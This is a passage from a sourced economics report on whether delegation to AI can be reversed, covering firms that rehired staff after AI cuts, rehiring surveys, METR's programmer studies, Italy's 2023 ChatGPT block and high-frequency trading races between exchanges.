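If Meta's systems perform poorly, returning the work to people will also be harder than it was for YouTube, because contractors who lose the work will move their staff to other clients or let them go, and new reviewers need training. Meta could pay a contractor to rebuild the teams, but this would take time. Meta may also be slower to notice that it needs them. At YouTube, reviewers' decisions not only caught bad videos but also trained the software and exposed its mistakes. Meta says that experts will keep testing its systems, but how many mistakes they find will depend heavily on how many posts they check. Users can appeal if they think the software got it wrong, but at YouTube in 2020 they appealed fewer than 3% of removals.

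## Firms that cut staff for AI and hired them back

Companies that hired people again after handing work to AI are a better test than welfare offices or exam regulators of whether competition prevents a retreat, because a company's rivals may keep using AI. News reports on such reversals mostly cite the same few companies, especially Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Klarna, Ford and IBM. These companies took back much less from AI than the headlines imply.

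### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had already cut calls by 2,000 a week. Its staff disagreed, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The dispute went to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

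The bank backed down on 21 August. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bank "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were therefore not redundant. The bank let the affected staff choose between staying and leaving with a payout. The offer to stay implies that they had not yet left, so the bank did not have to recruit or train anyone, and reversing the cuts cost it very little.

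The bank faced an overloaded call centre and a union that could take it before a tribunal. The bank's statement gave no sign that it had lost customers to other banks. Labour law made it harder for the bank to replace people with AI. The bank admitted an error about the jobs but not about the bot, and the union warned its members that the bank might still replace people with machines.

### Klarna's growing chatbot

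Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents (Hogg, 2024). The chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna outsources customer service (Fortune, 2024), so most of those agents would have worked for contractors, and Klarna had not dismissed 700 of its own employees. Its own workforce also shrank, from 5,527 people in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, but through a hiring freeze and by not replacing people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*.

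In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Mezha's Ukrainian summary of the interview, *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, reports that the agents would work from home and log in when needed, much as Uber drivers do, and that there were two so far. Klarna still expected its total workforce to fall from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year.

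Klarna kept its chatbot. People Matters, an Indian human-resources publication, reports that software still answers routine queries, while people handle unusual complaints and upset customers. On Klarna's results call for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the AI agent was doing the work of 853 people, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive). By Klarna's own measure, delegation to AI grew by more than a fifth in the year the company supposedly reversed course. The measure is imperfect because it tracks the volume of work, so it would also rise if customers asked more questions. Klarna had also just sold shares to the public and wanted to look efficient.

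Siemiatkowski still expects Klarna to need fewer staff. In February 2026 he predicted that it would have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, again by not replacing people who leave, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced an AI assistant that shops, arranges returns and books tables for customers. The company's rollback amounts to a promise that customers who want to reach a person can do so.

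### Ford's veteran engineers

Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford took on 350 experienced engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers. GoAuto, an Australian motoring site, adds that Ford had promoted some of them from within. Ford therefore did not undo a mass layoff, though news coverage in June 2026 often described the company as having replaced engineers with AI and then had to rehire them. Charles Poon, the vice-president in charge of hardware engineering, said that Ford had wrongly expected that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good product. Some of its most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't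 Enough*.

The new recruits run compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger engineers and reprogram AI tools that work badly. Ford has kept the tools. One uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check things like hose and electrical connections, and alerts the operator when something looks wrong.

By mid-2024 recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year. If each of the 350 engineers costs the company $250,000 a year (an assumption, and probably a generous one), cutting recall costs by 2 per cent would cover the $88 million total. Ford moved from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that lower warranty and recall costs were already worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ford still expects more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year. It credits a wider change of culture as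 well as the engineers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the hiring, but even a small part would justify the expense.

### IBM's entry-level jobs

IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Rob Thubron writes in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* that IBM had cut thousands of jobs the year before. The company has not said that its AI failed. Its AskHR assistant resolves 94 per cent of routine questions from staff about pay, leave and similar matters, and people deal with the rest. The new recruits are to work with customers, supervise AI systems and handle tasks that need judgement.

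Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, gave a different reason for the plan. She said that if the company stopped hiring beginners, it would have no experienced people in three to five years. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar decay of human skills to make delegation irreversible, but IBM has foreseen the problem and intends to pay to prevent it. How much it will pay is unclear, because tripling entry-level hiring may still mean few hires if the starting number is small.

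Other firms may be slower to follow IBM than to follow Ford. Ford keeps most of the benefit of fixing its own defects, but a company that pays to train beginners can lose them to competitors. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, found a cheaper way to keep people. Its chatbot handles about 47 per cent of customer enquiries, and according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, the company retrained many of its customer service staff as interior design advisers instead of eliminating about 8,500 jobs. A firm that does this can bring work back from AI more cheaply, at least for as long as the retrained staff remember their old work.

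### How often firms refill the jobs

The most quoted figure comes from the staffing firm Robert Half, which surveyed more than 2,000 American hiring managers. Fortune (2026) dates the survey to April. Robert Half's *Is the UK set for a wave of AI correction recruitment?* reports that 32 per cent of managers who had eliminated a role primarily because of AI later hired for the same or a similar position. The Canadian figure was 34 per cent.

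Several news sites, including People Matters, reported the 32 per cent as a share of all managers, not just of those who had cut a role because of AI. Robert Half's own *The AI hiring paradox* added to the confusion by stating that three in ten employers cut positions after adopting AI and later restored them. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39 per cent of business leaders had cut staff because of AI. If the same share of Robert Half's 2,000 managers had done so, about 780 had cut a role and 250 had refilled one, or one in eight of all the managers. If the 32 per cent applied to all managers, 640 would have refilled one. The narrower wording is probably right, because it is more exact and Robert Half repeats it on its website in *Navigating the AI era*.

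Managers who had refilled a role could give more than one reason. Forty per cent said that AI lacked the organisation's knowledge and context, 38 per cent that it needed more supervision or checking than they had expected, and 35 per cent that productivity had improved less than they had hoped. In Canada, 38 per cent said that demand had grown and they needed more capacity, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Hiring for that reason does not necessarily mean that a firm has lost confidence in its AI.

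The percentages are shares of managers, so a manager who cut ten positions and refilled one counts the same as a manager who refilled all ten. Robert Half does not report how many of these firms also stopped using the AI. Nor does it report how often firms refill jobs that they cut for other reasons, and without that figure one can't tell whether 32 per cent is high. Firms have had little time to reverse recent cuts, so the share could still rise.

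Robert Half earns money when companies hire. The web page that gives the 32 per cent figure also recommends staffing firms, and the press release predicts a "wave of AI correction recruitment" in Britain without giving any figure for British firms that have rehired. This is a reason for caution about the number, but not for dismissing it, since other surveys gave similar figures. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI* reports that Orgvue asked again in March 2026, and CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* reports that the outplacement firm Careerminds put a similar question to human-resources staff. Orgvue and Careerminds also sell services to firms that reorganise. The workplace analytics firm Visier examined the employment records of 2.4 million people instead of asking for opinions, and Skye Jacobs describes the results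 in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short*.

| Source | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | US managers who cut a role mainly because of AI | 32% refilled it or a similar one |
| Orgvue, 2026 | Organisations that dismissed staff because of AI | 32% had to rehire |
| Careerminds | Organisations with AI-led layoffs | 35.6% refilled more than half of the roles |
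| Visier | People laid off for any reason at 142 companies | 5.3% returned to the same employer |

Visier's figure is much lower partly because it leaves out jobs that went to somebody new, and it covers every kind of layoff. The rate held steady for several years and has only recently begun to rise. The figure suggests that when firms refill a role, they seldom get back the person who used to do it. Managers most often missed that person's knowledge of the organisation.

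Some of the surveys are not credible. In one by SHL, which sells recruitment tests, nearly one in five American workers said they had lost a job because of AI and that their employer had later asked them back. That would be tens of millions of people, but employers announced 87,714 job cuts because of AI in the first five months of 2026, according to a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reported by Forkast.

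### What made the firms retreat

In the layoff game, a firm gains by withdrawing AI on its own once errors cost more than the AI saves. Ford fits this best, because defects cost it billions and its customers could buy another make of car. Klarna was worried about its reputation, but it has not published an estimate of the customers or money it lost. At Commonwealth Bank, the problem affected staff before it affected customers. Competition pushed Ford, and perhaps Klarna, to reverse bad automation, while the pressure on the bank came mostly from a union.

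Competition evidently does not stop a firm from cutting back on AI while its rivals carry on. But no company here gave up AI entirely, the case in which the layoff game predicts heavy losses. At most, each withdrew it from the part of the work it did badly. This kind of rollback costs little because the firm keeps most of the savings. It need not be futile either, since a customer who reaches a person at Klarna does not then go to a rival's chatbot. Klarna's use of AI elsewhere, however, grew by far more than the two human agents in its pilot could have offset.

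The collection also leaves out the firms whose automation worked, because they had no reason to rehire and so do not appear in articles about reversals. The research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed job cuts on AI will hire people for similar work, often under new job titles. That would still leave half that had not rehired by then.

### More adoption and more cuts

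Job cuts that employers blame on AI have increased much faster than the known reversals. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 such cuts in 2025, which The Washington Times (2026) puts at 4.5 per cent of American layoffs. The monthly average in the first five months of 2026 was nearly four times the 2025 average, and employers named AI as the main reason for almost 40 per cent of the cuts they announced in May.

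These figures rely on what employers choose to say. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, reported by the New Jersey business association NJBIA, 59 per cent said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial trouble. When Gallup asked laid-off Americans in early 2026 why they had lost their jobs, 1 per cent named AI or automation as the main cause. Workers may not know the real reason, and many of them had lost their jobs before the recent increase, but the gap between their answers and employers' announcements is wide enough to suggest that employers overstate AI's role.

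The evidence on the use of AI is firmer. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) found that businesses were increasing their adoption of AI and their planned spending on it in every region and sector it tracks. They expected only a marginal net loss of jobs from AI over the following year, and small firms expected a gain. In Robert Half's research, 85 per cent of users were increasing their investment in AI. Many firms are therefore hiring people and buying more AI at the same time, as Ford did. This does not establish a ratchet, because there is no comparison with the growth that would have happened anyway, but it does rule out the possibility that the rehiring was part of a general retreat from AI.

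### Programmers who would not go without AI

So far, firms have mostly reversed staff cuts where AI did part of a job worse than people. Programming gives some idea of what changes once the tools improve. In early 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and change). It randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and those tasks took 19 per cent longer than the rest.

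METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the old one. Those ten took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less. The uncertainty range of both estimates includes a small slowdown, and METR thinks they understate the benefit because the people and tasks with most to gain tended to stay out of the study. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

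METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put some people off. It believes the problem affected only a minority of programmers and tasks. These people had not lost the ability to program. A task that takes twenty hours by hand presumably took about twenty hours before AI, but the programmer now knows there is a quicker way. An employer that gave up AI while others kept it would have to pay for the extra eighteen hours, and perhaps offer higher wages to keep staff who could use AI elsewhere. Commonwealth Bank faced neither cost when it kept its 45 people.

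METR's earlier experiment also found that programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them can be quite unreliable. That weakens the mechanism that worked at Ford, because a firm withdraws bad AI only if somebody notices that it is bad. Ford could see the problem in its recall bills, and Commonwealth Bank could see it when team leaders were answering the phones. A programmer whom AI slows down may believe that it saves time, and in early 2025 it took a controlled experiment to detect the slowdown.

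## Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

Unlike METR's programmers, who could refuse to work without AI, programmers in Italy officially had to manage without ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. OpenAI blocked the service throughout Italy after a regulator restricted how the company could use Italians' data. Neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare Italian workers and firms with similar ones abroad.

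### The order of 30 March

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, opened an investigation after the press reported the fault, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the Garante's president signed an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

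The leak was only part of the reason for the block. La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023) reported that the Garante found OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for gathering it in bulk to train its models. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages, according to ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts*.

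The Garante's order restricted data processing, and OpenAI itself then blocked users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. OpenAI had 20 days to tell the Garante what it was doing to comply, and it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide sales.

The order had some features of an emergency power. One official issued it alone, and the Garante's board ratified it nine days later. It had no end date, and AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that it would last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law.

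### How service returned

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and the two sides talked by video two days later. OpenAI then asked the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend it on conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out. By 30 April OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT, and show users a notice before they signed up
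- let people object to this use, and let them correct false statements about themselves or have their data erased
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest" instead
- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

OpenAI also had to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age verification by the end of that month.

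OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, the company made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form that let people anywhere in the EU refuse to have their data used for training. The Garante had required such a tool only for people in Italy.

This was a negotiated settlement, though OpenAI kept what mattered most to it, the ability to train on people's data. The Garante had objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for this training, but its conditions allowed OpenAI to claim a legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without asking first, provided people can object. In return, the Garante got most of the safeguards it wanted within a month and kept its investigation open. *Exclusive-Italy watchdog to review other AI systems after ChatGPT brief ban* reported that the Garante also planned to examine other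 AI platforms and hire AI experts.

### The fine and the court

The investigation ended in November 2024 with a €15 million fine. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users among the violations. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign, although its 2023 conditions had already required an information campaign.

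A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it a year later. The court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts OpenAI's fine as the only one in Europe over generative AI under the EU's privacy law. The Garante thus got more from blocking access for four weeks than from the fine, which took it over a year and a half to impose.

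### What developers did without ChatGPT

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, from Monday to Thursday in the week before the block and the week after. They ended the study period on the second Thursday because the next day was Good Friday.

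On an average day, 23 per cent of these users did productive work on GitHub, such as submitting code. After the block, the Italian share rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to the other countries, but the change was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so the block is unlikely to have reduced the number of active developers by more than about 4 per cent.

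The average combines newer and older users, who responded differently. Those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 8 per cent more likely to do productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The higher acceptance rate holds up after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, but the rise in activity is less certain. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving inexperienced programmers faulty code that took time to fix, though they acknowledge that it may simply have been a distraction. The effect peaked on the second working day and then shrank.

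After the block, Italian developers as a whole became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request), with a larger fall among older users. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared people working on the same projects and found that experienced Italians were about a fifth less likely to work on a given project on a given day.

Press coverage and later papers have often repeated a much larger figure from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the same study with about 8,000 users. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent for two business days and then recovered. The 2024 paper replaces that version and finds no such fall.

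Many Italians looked for a way round the block. The usual one is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On Google's scale from 0 to 100, Italian searches for VPNs on the first working day were 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected based on other EU countries. Searches then fell back over three days. Use of the hardest-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use, so they can't say how many people succeeded. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), a conference paper on about 15,000 posts on X, found that most were hostile to the block and users were sharing ways to evade it.

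### What investors and analysts did

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares the share prices of 228 firms listed in Italy with those of 228 firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in the EU or in Britain. It counts a firm as exposed to ChatGPT if the firm is in the information industry or in professional, scientific and technical services, where ChatGPT could help with many tasks.

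During the four-week block, the shares of exposed firms trailed those of other firms by about 4 per cent in Italy but beat them by 4.7 per cent abroad, a gap of about 9 per cent. More than half of that gap is a gain that exposed Italian firms missed. Small and young firms suffered most, while the Italian market as a whole did not move measurably. The exposed Italian firms had not closed the gap two months after ChatGPT returned.

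The loss is too large to be the cost of a month without a chatbot. If a firm's shares are worth 15 times its annual profit, a 9 per cent fall equals about 16 months of profit, while losing a whole month's profit would justify a fall of only about half a per cent. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had lost confidence in the long-term prospects of such firms in Italy because they feared more regulation. That would explain why prices did not recover, but it would also mean that the figure mostly measures fear of future restrictions. The figure could also reflect unrelated news, because the calculation gives the largest firms the most weight and bad news at a few of them could produce much of the gap. Bertomeu and colleagues found no similar pattern after a 2022 warning about Italy's credit rating, which makes general worries about Italy a less likely cause but does not rule out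 news about particular firms.

Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing. During the block, analysts based in Italy became about 11 percentage points less likely to issue a forecast for a firm in a given month than foreign analysts covering the same firm. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, focuses on this effect, and its abstract does not mention the fall in share prices. It also reports that AI-detection software found less AI-written text in the Italian analysts' work during the block. Analysts whose earlier reports looked most like AI writing reduced their number of forecasts the most, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause. The forecasts also became less accurate.

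### What a withdrawal would cost today

The block was short, covered one product and came four months after ChatGPT's release. Most of its features make the measured effects a poor guide to the losses from giving up AI in 2026, but some would lead to overestimates and others to underestimates.

| Feature of the Italian case | Likely error if applied to a withdrawal today |
|---|---|
| Developers kept other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot | Too low |
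| Users could evade the block | Too low |
| Few firms had yet reorganised their work around ChatGPT | Too low |
| ChatGPT made more mistakes than current systems | Too low |
| The block lasted four weeks, and people expected it to end | Too low for losses that build up over time |
| The block came without warning | Too high for a planned withdrawal |
| Share prices reflect fear of later regulation | Too high for the cost of lost access |

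The GitHub result is the one most affected by the quality of the tool. ChatGPT was probably not saving developers much in April 2023, which would explain why the block left their output unchanged. METR's experiments suggest that AI became more useful to programmers during 2025, so a block today might well reduce output. Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimate is therefore closer to a minimum for the effect of a block. The 9 per cent fall in share prices can't serve as a maximum, because nobody knows how much of it the block caused.

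The effects of a longer block are harder to judge. Kreitmeir and Raschky observed only four working days, when people were still adjusting, and some of that disruption would fade. A lasting withdrawal would also give foreign competitors time to win customers, an effect that a study of a four-week block could not measure. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, raised this worry within days, saying that if the block lasted Italy would "have a gap compared to all other European countries".

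### Costly or futile

The block seems to have done Italy little economic harm. Developers' overall activity did not fall, though some experienced programmers and financial analysts got less done, and only the share-price study suggests heavy losses. OpenAI lost access to a large European market, which gave the Garante its bargaining power. Unlike a firm that gives up its own tools, a regulator that blocks somebody else's product does not disrupt its own work.

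The block was partly futile because some Italians evaded it and kept using ChatGPT itself, but the analysts' reports show that some use did stop. Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so the block probably restricted employees at large firms more than programmers at home. The Garante was also trying to change how OpenAI handled personal data, which it could do without reducing the use of AI. *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, an academic critique, calls the block a flawed effort by regulators who did not understand what was distinctive about the technology. This is a fair objection to using a national order to keep people off a website, but it is less persuasive about the privacy notices and the objection form, which OpenAI did introduce.

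Comparable evidence from other countries is scarce. OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, where the authorities told social media platforms in February 2023 to remove ways of reaching it. Bertomeu and colleagues note that this happened gradually and through informal channels, so researchers have no clear date to base a comparison on.

A private company enforced its restriction on AI more tightly than Italy did. Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis, began treating the use of AI as plagiarism in 2023. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the share of articles written with AI had risen from about 1.6 per cent to 13.5 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and it fell steeply once the company enforced the rule. Researchers measured this with detection software, which would miss writers who learned to disguise AI text. Seeking Alpha could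 reject an article, whereas the Garante had no direct way to stop somebody from using ChatGPT through a VPN. But the company's rule applied only to its own website, so a writer could publish the same article elsewhere.

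## Stock exchanges and the race for speed

Italy's block lasted four weeks, too short to show what happens once machines have done a job for decades and anyone who stopped using them would lose business to rivals. Share trading is closer to that situation. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Software now handles nearly all of them, and exchanges record the time of every order to a tiny fraction of a second, so economists can measure what the competition costs.

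Most of this software is not AI in the modern sense. It follows rules that programmers wrote, such as withdrawing an offer when a related price moves, and the fastest firms build those rules into their hardware. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, treats the era of speed as separate from the era of AI. But the software decides what to buy and at what price without human approval, and it spread because it was cheaper and faster. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over most market making. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. Investors gained at first because the algorithms narrowed spreads.

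### How a stale price starts a race

Most exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that this rule causes the race for speed.

Suppose a market maker offers 400 shares at £10.00 each, and a jump in American index futures makes them worth half a penny more. The market maker and five other fast firms see the jump at the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while the others send orders to buy at the old price. If all six are equally fast, chance decides whose message the exchange handles first. Five times out of six a rival wins and makes £2 at the market maker's expense. Economists call this profit latency arbitrage. The winner has no more information than the losers and gains only because the exchange handles messages one at a time.

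Market makers recover the money from investors by widening the spread. In the model, a market maker breaks even when

n × s/2 = (p + q) × L(s)

where s is the spread, n is how often investors come to trade, and L(s) is the market maker's average loss from a jump in the price. Jumps that everyone sees at once happen at rate p, and jumps that one well-informed trader sees first happen at rate q. The number of fast firms does not appear. In the example, a fast market maker loses £1.67 per race on average and also gives up the 33p it could expect from racing for somebody else's offer, so it needs £2 per race however many firms compete.

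More competitors therefore don't shrink the prize but only raise the speed a firm needs to win it, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes. In *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, Romero (2015) gives the example of a $300 million private project from 2010. Firms have since adopted microwave links, and in 2021 they were planning dedicated satellites.

The proposed remedy is to hold an auction at short fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange would treat all orders within an interval as simultaneous and complete all trades at one price. In the earlier example, the market maker could cancel any time before the auction. If it failed to, its five rivals would bid against one another until the price reached about £10.005, and being first would earn nothing. The term p would drop out of the equation and the spread would narrow. Machines would still do all the trading, but they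 would compete on price instead of speed.

### What the races cost investors

When trading firms race to take the same offer, ordinary market data show only the order that won, so outsiders cannot see that a race took place. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange, for the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses them to count the cases in which several firms tried to take the same offer at almost the same time and some of them failed.

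| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average share of the 100 largest companies | 537, about one a minute |
| Usual gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Share of races that the top six firms win | 82% |
| Cost to investors | About 0.5 basis points, or 50p on a £10,000 trade |

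Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would make trading about 17 per cent cheaper for investors. They put the money at stake at roughly £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. They extrapolated the world figure from nine weeks of trading in London, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Budish also helped to propose the remedy, so he has an interest in the problem being large, but his two co-authors worked for the regulator, and the paper plays down the harm to ordinary savers. Both sides of the public argument can find support in it, because a cost of 50p on £10,000 does little harm to anyone's pension, but $5 billion a year is a lot of money for the few firms and exchanges that share it.

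Newer data have not settled whether the races have grown. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of Chicago futures trading, found separate transactions within a few microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the exchange's batching of orders could produce the same pattern. The public feed omits the failed attempts that would show which explanation is right.

### What a firm loses by dropping out

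In the model, a market maker that stopped paying for speed would lose its stale offer in every race instead of in five out of six. But it would still break even on the ordinary spread, because quoting would no longer mean giving up racing profits. The London data also indicate that slower firms can survive, since firms outside the top six supplied about 58 per cent of the offers that racers picked off.

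A firm that drops out alone therefore loses its share of the prize but saves what it was spending on speed, and it is not forced out of business. The remaining firms split the same prize, and investors pay the same spread. In the automation game, by contrast, a firm that holds back alone loses money but does reduce total automation.

However, those slower firms still use software. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin in a race, so a human market maker's prices would be out of date after almost every jump. A firm can stop racing at modest cost, but it can't realistically go back to human traders while everyone else trades by machine.

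### Why exchanges keep the race going

An exchange could end the race in its own market by switching to auctions. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) explain in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* why the large exchanges haven't. American rules let every exchange trade every share and make it easy for brokers to compare prices across exchanges, so no exchange can charge much for trading. The average fee in 2015 was a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade.

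Exchanges sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. A fast connection to Nasdaq is useless on the New York Stock Exchange, so each exchange has a monopoly on fast access to its own market. The three main American exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from selling this access in 2015, several times their income from trading fees. Assuming growth of 10 per cent a year, Budish and colleagues estimate the 2022 figure at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

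In their model, an exchange that switched alone would attract all trading to its new auctions, even if it charged a fee. Market makers there would no longer lose money in races, so they would offer narrower spreads. If a second exchange then copied the auctions, competition would drive fees back to zero, and neither exchange could sell speed any longer. All the exchanges would end up worse off than before, so they can rationally keep the race going as long as each expects the others to copy quickly.

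The model implies that, with three exchange groups and six fast firms, exchanges can together capture at most 30 per cent of the racing profits by selling speed, or 10 per cent each if they share equally. An exchange that switched alone would capture more than 83 per cent until another copied it. A rough calculation that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year suggests that a lead of about two and a half years would make switching worthwhile. Budish and colleagues allow for more of the market's real frictions and estimate one to two years. They suggest that a regulator could protect the first exchange to switch from being copied for a period of that length. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, invited proposals for rarely traded shares and signalled that it might grant similar protection.

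If one exchange switched to auctions on its own, its gains would be brief and it would permanently lose its income from speed. Exchanges hold back for this reason, not because switching alone would ruin them. Investors could pay for an auction exchange, but each loses too little to the race for speed to bother.

### Chicago and IEX

The Chicago Stock Exchange, the only American exchange to propose a full remedy, had little to lose because its market share was very small and it earned little from speed. In 2017 it asked to delay orders that take an offer but not messages that cancel one. Larger exchanges objected. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. This fits the model well, though it is a single case and regulators had their own doubts about the plan.

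The Investors Exchange (IEX) raised more than $100 million before the SEC approved it as an exchange in June 2016. It delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), at least 35 times the usual winning margin in London. During the delay, IEX checks prices elsewhere and updates customers' orders that are tied to the market price. In the original design, the delay did not protect ordinary offers, because a message to cancel one had to wait just as long. In 2020 IEX added a type of order that moves ordinary offers automatically when a price seems about to change. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trading firm, challenged the SEC's approval of this order type in court and lost.

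IEX has usually handled about 2 to 3 per cent of American share trading, while the largest exchange in Budish and colleagues' data had 25 per cent. The model predicts that an exchange offering a full remedy would take the whole market. IEX solved only part of the problem, so its small share doesn't refute the prediction, but it does give some reason to doubt that customers move as freely as the model assumes. Brokers choose where to send their clients' orders, and some exchanges pay them for the business. IEX does show that an exchange can slow its machines down and stay in business for a decade, although the race for speed continued elsewhere.

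### Taiwan moves the other way

Taiwan's stock exchange used to run auctions throughout the day. It shortened the interval between them to ten seconds in February 2014 and to five that December, according to its own chronology (TWSE). On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading, except at the opening and closing of the market. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the change had taken a decade to prepare and that no other major market had been running such auctions all day.

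In The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading to be implemented on March 23, 2020* (2018), the exchange explained that other major markets traded continuously and that it expected better efficiency and transparency. It did not claim to be losing business, so matching other markets was apparently enough reason to switch.

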